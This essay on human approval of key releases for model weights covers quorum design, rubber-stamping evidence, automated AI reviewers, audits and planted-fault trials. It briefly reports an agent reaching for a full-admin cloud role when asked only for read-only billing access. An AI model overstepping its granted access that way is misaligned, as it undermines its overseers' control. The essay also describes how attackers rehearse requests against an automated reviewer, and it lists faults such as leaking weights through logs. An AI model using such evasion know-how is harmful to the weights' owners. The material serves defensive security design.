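Even an attentive approver needs enough information to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched prompts off, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information (some reports fall under both). In one case, an agent asked permission to run a Python set-up script. Approving that routine-looking command permits whatever the script contains.

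A request to admit a new measurement has the same defect unless approvers can reproduce the build and check the hash themselves.

Approvers who read code carefully may still sign an authorization without looking at it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, which is not a reliable difference. A team known for careful code review may therefore miss that a request raises the limit from 1,020 machines to 10,200.

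Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. These are self-reports, so the survey can't establish what caused the difference, but it gives little support for relying on awareness training.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly which lines have changed, less often gave careless approval to four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. An authorization request should probably also show a diff, covering all seven of its fields as well as the code.

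### Approvers who rely on each other

Suppose each of two approvers misses 30% of faulty requests. If they judge independently, both miss 9% of them. If the second copies the first, the pair misses 30%, and the second signature adds only protection against a stolen account.

In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (2024), Dietlind Cymek, a psychologist in Berlin, had people search images for rare targets in a task modelled on breast-cancer screening. Each of two experiments compared about 20 people working alone with 40 working in pairs, with one partner checking after the other. When the second checker could not see the first one's marks, neither checker put in less effort. When the marks were visible, second checkers spent significantly less time searching.

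They did not find significantly fewer targets, though, and in both experiments the pairs found more than people working alone. Cymek therefore measured a loss of effort but no loss of detection. She also cites an earlier experiment in which the second person to check a document spent less time and missed more errors when the first checker was highly reliable. A respected senior engineer who always signs first could have the same effect on the second approver.

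Hospitals often require two nurses to check a drug. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research, cites observations in which nurses carried out over 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* reports that a researcher who watched nurses on children's wards found the required second signature "performative at best". One nurse asked why she should repeat the whole process when the dose had not changed in three shifts. An approver who renews the same deployment every month could ask the same question.

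This evidence applies fairly well here, because a quorum of two is also a double check by colleagues who know each other. The key service can hide the first approver's decision until the second has decided. It can also require each approver's own build machine to report a hash, which is harder to copy than a click.

The voting rule matters just as much. In a two-of-five quorum, a request might go to all five approvers and pass as soon as any two sign, even if the other three refuse. If each approver independently misses 30% of faulty requests, at least two will sign a faulty one 47% of the time. The quorum achieves the 9% rate only if a single refusal stops the request. Someone outside the group can then settle the disagreement.

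Salerno and colleagues recommend separating refusal of one action from refusal of the whole approach. In a key service, an approver who refuses should have to record whether they object to the number of machines or to the program itself. Otherwise, the engineer can change a small detail and resubmit the same program to more lenient approvers.

### Routes that need no approval

People who find approval tiresome look for ways to avoid it. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule to let certain commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules allow more than they appear to, because a rule that lets any Python program run allows nearly any action.

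Claude Code's users can grant themselves these exemptions, whereas a quorum should control a key service's policy, so the percentages don't apply to key services, though the temptation to avoid repeated approvals still exists there. Researchers who want to stop waiting might ask the quorum to accept any program their team has signed, and the quorum might agree in order to stop the requests. Every later key release would then comply with an approved policy, even though nobody had approved the software receiving the key.

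The other routes are those earlier designs left open: a Vault administrator who can read the data keys directly, an inference machine that passes weights to its neighbours, or an emergency procedure that has become the usual one. Unlike the other causes of nominal control, better approvers can't fix these, because approvers can't decide on releases that never reach them.

### Whether an AI model can be one of the reviewers

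In May 2025, Anthropic said that Claude was augmenting the company's review of routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. For example, Claude reviewed minor updates to changes that people had already approved. The word "augmenting" leaves open whether Claude's review can ever replace a person's.

Letting a model review the smallest changes can free people's attention for the rest. Suppose two reviewers each have 40 hours for the 80 new versions in the example training run, or half an hour per version. If a model handles the 60 smallest changes, each reviewer has two hours for each of the remaining 20. A model also doesn't tire. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that its testers saw, however long the session had lasted.

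Automated review can also catch requests that exceed their stated purpose. Inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and an automated reviewer blocked Claude when it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. A similar check on a key service could flag an authorization for 1,020 machines when the stated purpose requires 50.

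The argument against using a model as a reviewer is that it may remove an independent check. An attacker can't easily test variations of a request on two colleagues, but may be able to submit them to a copy of the model until one passes. The model may also have written the code it is reviewing. Finally, whoever administers the reviewing model's instructions and settings may be able to influence its decisions.

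The calculation below assumes that each person independently misses 30% of faulty requests. The first column of results uses the 11% miss rate of Anthropic's automated reviewer, and the second assumes that an attacker has found a change the model always approves.

| Reviewers | Faulty requests that pass, model misses 11% | Faulty requests that pass, attacker has rehearsed |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 9% | 9% |
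| One person and a model | 3.3% | 30% |
| Two people and a model | 1% | 9% |

Replacing the second human approver with an automated reviewer helps the system catch honest mistakes but weakens it against a determined attacker. It also leaves only one human account to steal. For keys to valuable weights, an automated reviewer should therefore be able to refuse a request or return it with questions, but its approval should never count towards the quorum.

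The 1% is probably optimistic. In Anthropic's test, the automated reviewer missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those (5%), compared with 13.6% of all the commands. People seem to do worse on the cases that the software misses. They would probably do even worse if they could see that the software had passed the request, because second checkers who saw the first checker's marks spent less time searching. Approvers should decide before they see the model's verdict.

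A thief could realistically rehearse attacks on the automated reviewer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks writing such attacks, and Anthropic used the successful ones to improve the reviewer. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks, including some that Anthropic had never seen, fell from 12% to 7%, but a thief still needs only one attack to succeed.

If a model screens out routine changes, the definition of "routine" is itself a control, because an attacker will try to make a malicious change look minor. People should review any change to code that touches weights, settings, logs or network connections, whatever its size. They should also read a random tenth of the changes the model passed, which is six in the example.

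Automated approval of agents' actions has become common faster than automated review of code. Anthropic made automated approval the default for most Claude Code users in August 2026 and for all its own staff who use the tool. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 12% relied on another AI tool to review agents' code and 21% relied on another developer. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at a customer company who lets the automated reviewer approve everything in his own coding work, but personally checks what Claude writes when it reviews colleagues' code.

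Anthropic still recommends that humans review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. A change to a key service's release policy is one such change.

### An audit of who decided what

People outside the key service's team should carry out the audit, perhaps every quarter and after any large change. It needs access to the key service's records, the scheduler's records and the list of permissions, and it goes through six steps:

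1. **Match every release to an authorization.** Software does this for the whole period and lists any release without a valid authorization number.
2. **Trace a sample by hand.** For perhaps 50 releases, the auditors follow the number to the authorization, to the named people who signed it, and to what those people saw when they signed. They choose some from each kind of work and include every export and emergency.
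3. **Work backwards from the machines.** The auditors take a list of machines that ran the model, from the scheduler or the network equipment, and look for each one's release. A machine with no release got the weights another way.
4. **List everyone who can change the policy alone.** They go by actual permissions, not job titles, and include people who can reset approvers' passwords, sign software, edit the machine inventory or control an outside key. The list should be empty.
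5. **Try it without the approvers.** On a test copy of the system, they remove the approvers' signatures and request a harmless test key by every route they know of. Each of these requests should fail.
6. **Measure how people approve.** The auditors collect the four measures in the table below and compare them with the previous audit.

Matching has to cover every release because a sample can miss a rare unapproved one. If auditors trace 300 random releases and all have a valid approval, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all releases lack one. That still allows nearly 9,600 unapproved releases out of the example training cluster's 956,000, and a thief needs only one. The hand-traced sample is for finding approvals that are formally valid but make no sense.

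This record-keeping is far from universal. Only 20% of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed logged or audited what their agents did.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Warning sign | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Requests that approvers refused, narrowed or questioned until the requester withdrew them, as a share of all requests | None for months | The requests were good |
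| Decision time | From opening a request to signing it | Less time than it takes to read | The approver had already read the code |
| Age of standing approvals | Days since people last reviewed each approval in force | Older than its planned end, or its signers have left | Few, for an approval that permits new releases |
| Emergency use | Emergency approvals as a share of all approvals of new versions | More than planned, such as 4 in 80 | A run of real faults |

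Measuring decision time from submission can mislead because it includes time spent in the queue. In the code reviews that Yu and colleagues studied, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours while reviewers' comments became fewer and shorter. The requests probably waited longer in a queue, and the reviewers may have spent less time reading them. Decision time should therefore be measured from when the approver opens the request, and auditors should also check whether the approver opened the diff.

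The refusal rate alone can't show whether approvers are checking requests. Suppose one request in 200 is faulty. Over 80 requests, a perfect approver has a 67% chance of seeing no faulty ones and therefore refusing nothing, just like an approver who never reads the requests.

Medicine has the same problem on a larger scale. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) compared 23 studies of software that warns doctors about a prescription. Across the studies, doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the warnings, and experts who checked the overrides judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate. The override rate is therefore a poor measure of how carefully people respond to warnings unless someone also examines the individual cases.

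A high refusal rate doesn't prove that human approval is working either. Approvers may refuse dozens of requests for spelling mistakes or missing ticket numbers but approve the one that leaks the weights. Auditors should read the reasons for the refusals and count those that kept a key from an unsuitable program, machine or person.

Asking approvers whether they feel in control is a weak test of whether their approval decides anything. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people each supervised a simulated AI assistant under one of three approval systems. They reported similarly high control under all three, although one system stopped far fewer unwanted actions than the others.

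### Trials with faulty requests

Because real attacks are rare, the developer has to supply some of the faulty requests. Airport screening machines already insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags because, as Cymek explains, people often miss targets that seldom appear. The fake images keep screeners used to finding weapons. A key service could use planted requests the same way, and also to measure how often approvers miss faulty ones.

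The developer should announce that tests will take place over the coming months, but not when or which requests will be tests. Approvers are then less likely to feel tricked, and one who mistakenly refuses a genuine request can explain that they thought it was a test. The audit team, not the approvers' managers, should write the test requests. Each one must name a test key, so that nothing leaks if the quorum approves it.

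The faults should resemble what an attacker or a careless engineer would submit:

- a measurement that doesn't match the source code in the request
- a research program under an authorization meant for inference
- a machine limit ten times too high
- an export to an address that differs from the partner's real one by a letter
- a code change that writes weights to a log a little at a time

Testing with a variety of faults matters because people catch some much better than others, and an attacker who knew which ones they miss would choose those. In the hospital simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff found or avoided a median of six of the eight planted hazards. While 95% drew up the correct volume of the drug, only 55% noticed the patient's documented allergy. When asked to double-check, staff carried out a median of one of the seven steps.

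A perfect score in a small trial is weaker evidence than it looks. If approvers really miss a share p of faulty requests, the chance that they refuse all of n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Faulty requests, all refused | Miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 10% |
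| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If approvers refuse all 30 faulty requests in a test, their true miss rate could still be about 10%. If they miss one of the 30, it could be as high as 15%. If the 30 requests cover six kinds of fault, with five of each, the miss rate for any one kind could be as high as 45% even when approvers refuse all five.

A team that handles 80 real requests in 54 days, and adds one faulty request for every ten real ones, needs about seven months to run 30 trials. A team that approves only two deployments a month can't hide the trials among its real requests, because the trials would outnumber them. It would do better to set aside an afternoon twice a year to judge 20 old requests, some of them altered. The approvers will be more alert than usual then, so the result is a best case.

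The trials should record each approver's decision separately to show whether they judge independently. If two approvers each miss 30 of 100 faulty requests and judge independently, about 9 requests should get past both. If 25 or 30 get past both, either one approver is copying the other or both overlook the same kind of fault. Hiding the first decision from the second approver in the next round of trials would help to show which.

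A poor result should prompt changes to the system before discipline. If approvers miss the altered machine limit, the request form should highlight it. If they miss the code that leaks data through a log, blocking the program from writing to that log makes more sense than telling approvers to read more carefully.

### When control over the policy is enough

One could object that people don't need to see each key release if a quorum has already decided which software may have the key, on how many machines and until when. On this view, every release carries out a human decision, just as a bank pays a standing order without phoning the customer.

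Most key releases don't need human review, because a person would only repeat the software's checks. The test for nominal control doesn't require such review either. Control is nominal if the releases would have been the same without the approvers. If a quorum refused version 13 of the inference program, its refusal changed the outcome for every machine that would otherwise have run that version.

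But people then have to make real decisions when they set the policy, and Yan's experiment shows how this can fail. Some participants supervised the assistant by setting rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decisions, and later approved 67% of the unwanted actions the assistant asked about. This group blocked about 40% of unwanted actions, against 60% for the group that was asked to approve each action individually.

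The participants were not security staff, and the task took about 11 minutes, so the percentages mean little for a key service. It is more useful to know that people had approved, at the time, 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 actions without anyone having to pay attention. A policy protects to the extent that it decides cases in advance, because any clause that sends them back to a busy person depends on that person's attention.

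Control over the policy is enough when all of the following hold:

- The policy names specific programs, models, limits and end dates, so that its authors would accept every release it permits.
- The people who vote can understand each change, and in trials they do refuse the faulty ones.
- No one person can change the policy, the software that applies it, or the lists it relies on.
- Every release follows the policy, and the audit finds no machine that got the weights another way.
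- Somebody compares actual use with what the quorum had in mind, and can withdraw an approval.

Public inference can meet these conditions, and so can a long training run if two people really do read each new version.

Exports and research jobs that need the full weights can't be approved automatically. Software can confirm that an export goes to the approved address and that a research program has the approved hash, but it can't judge whether the partner should have the model or whether the experiment justifies letting new code read every weight. A person has to review each of these requests.
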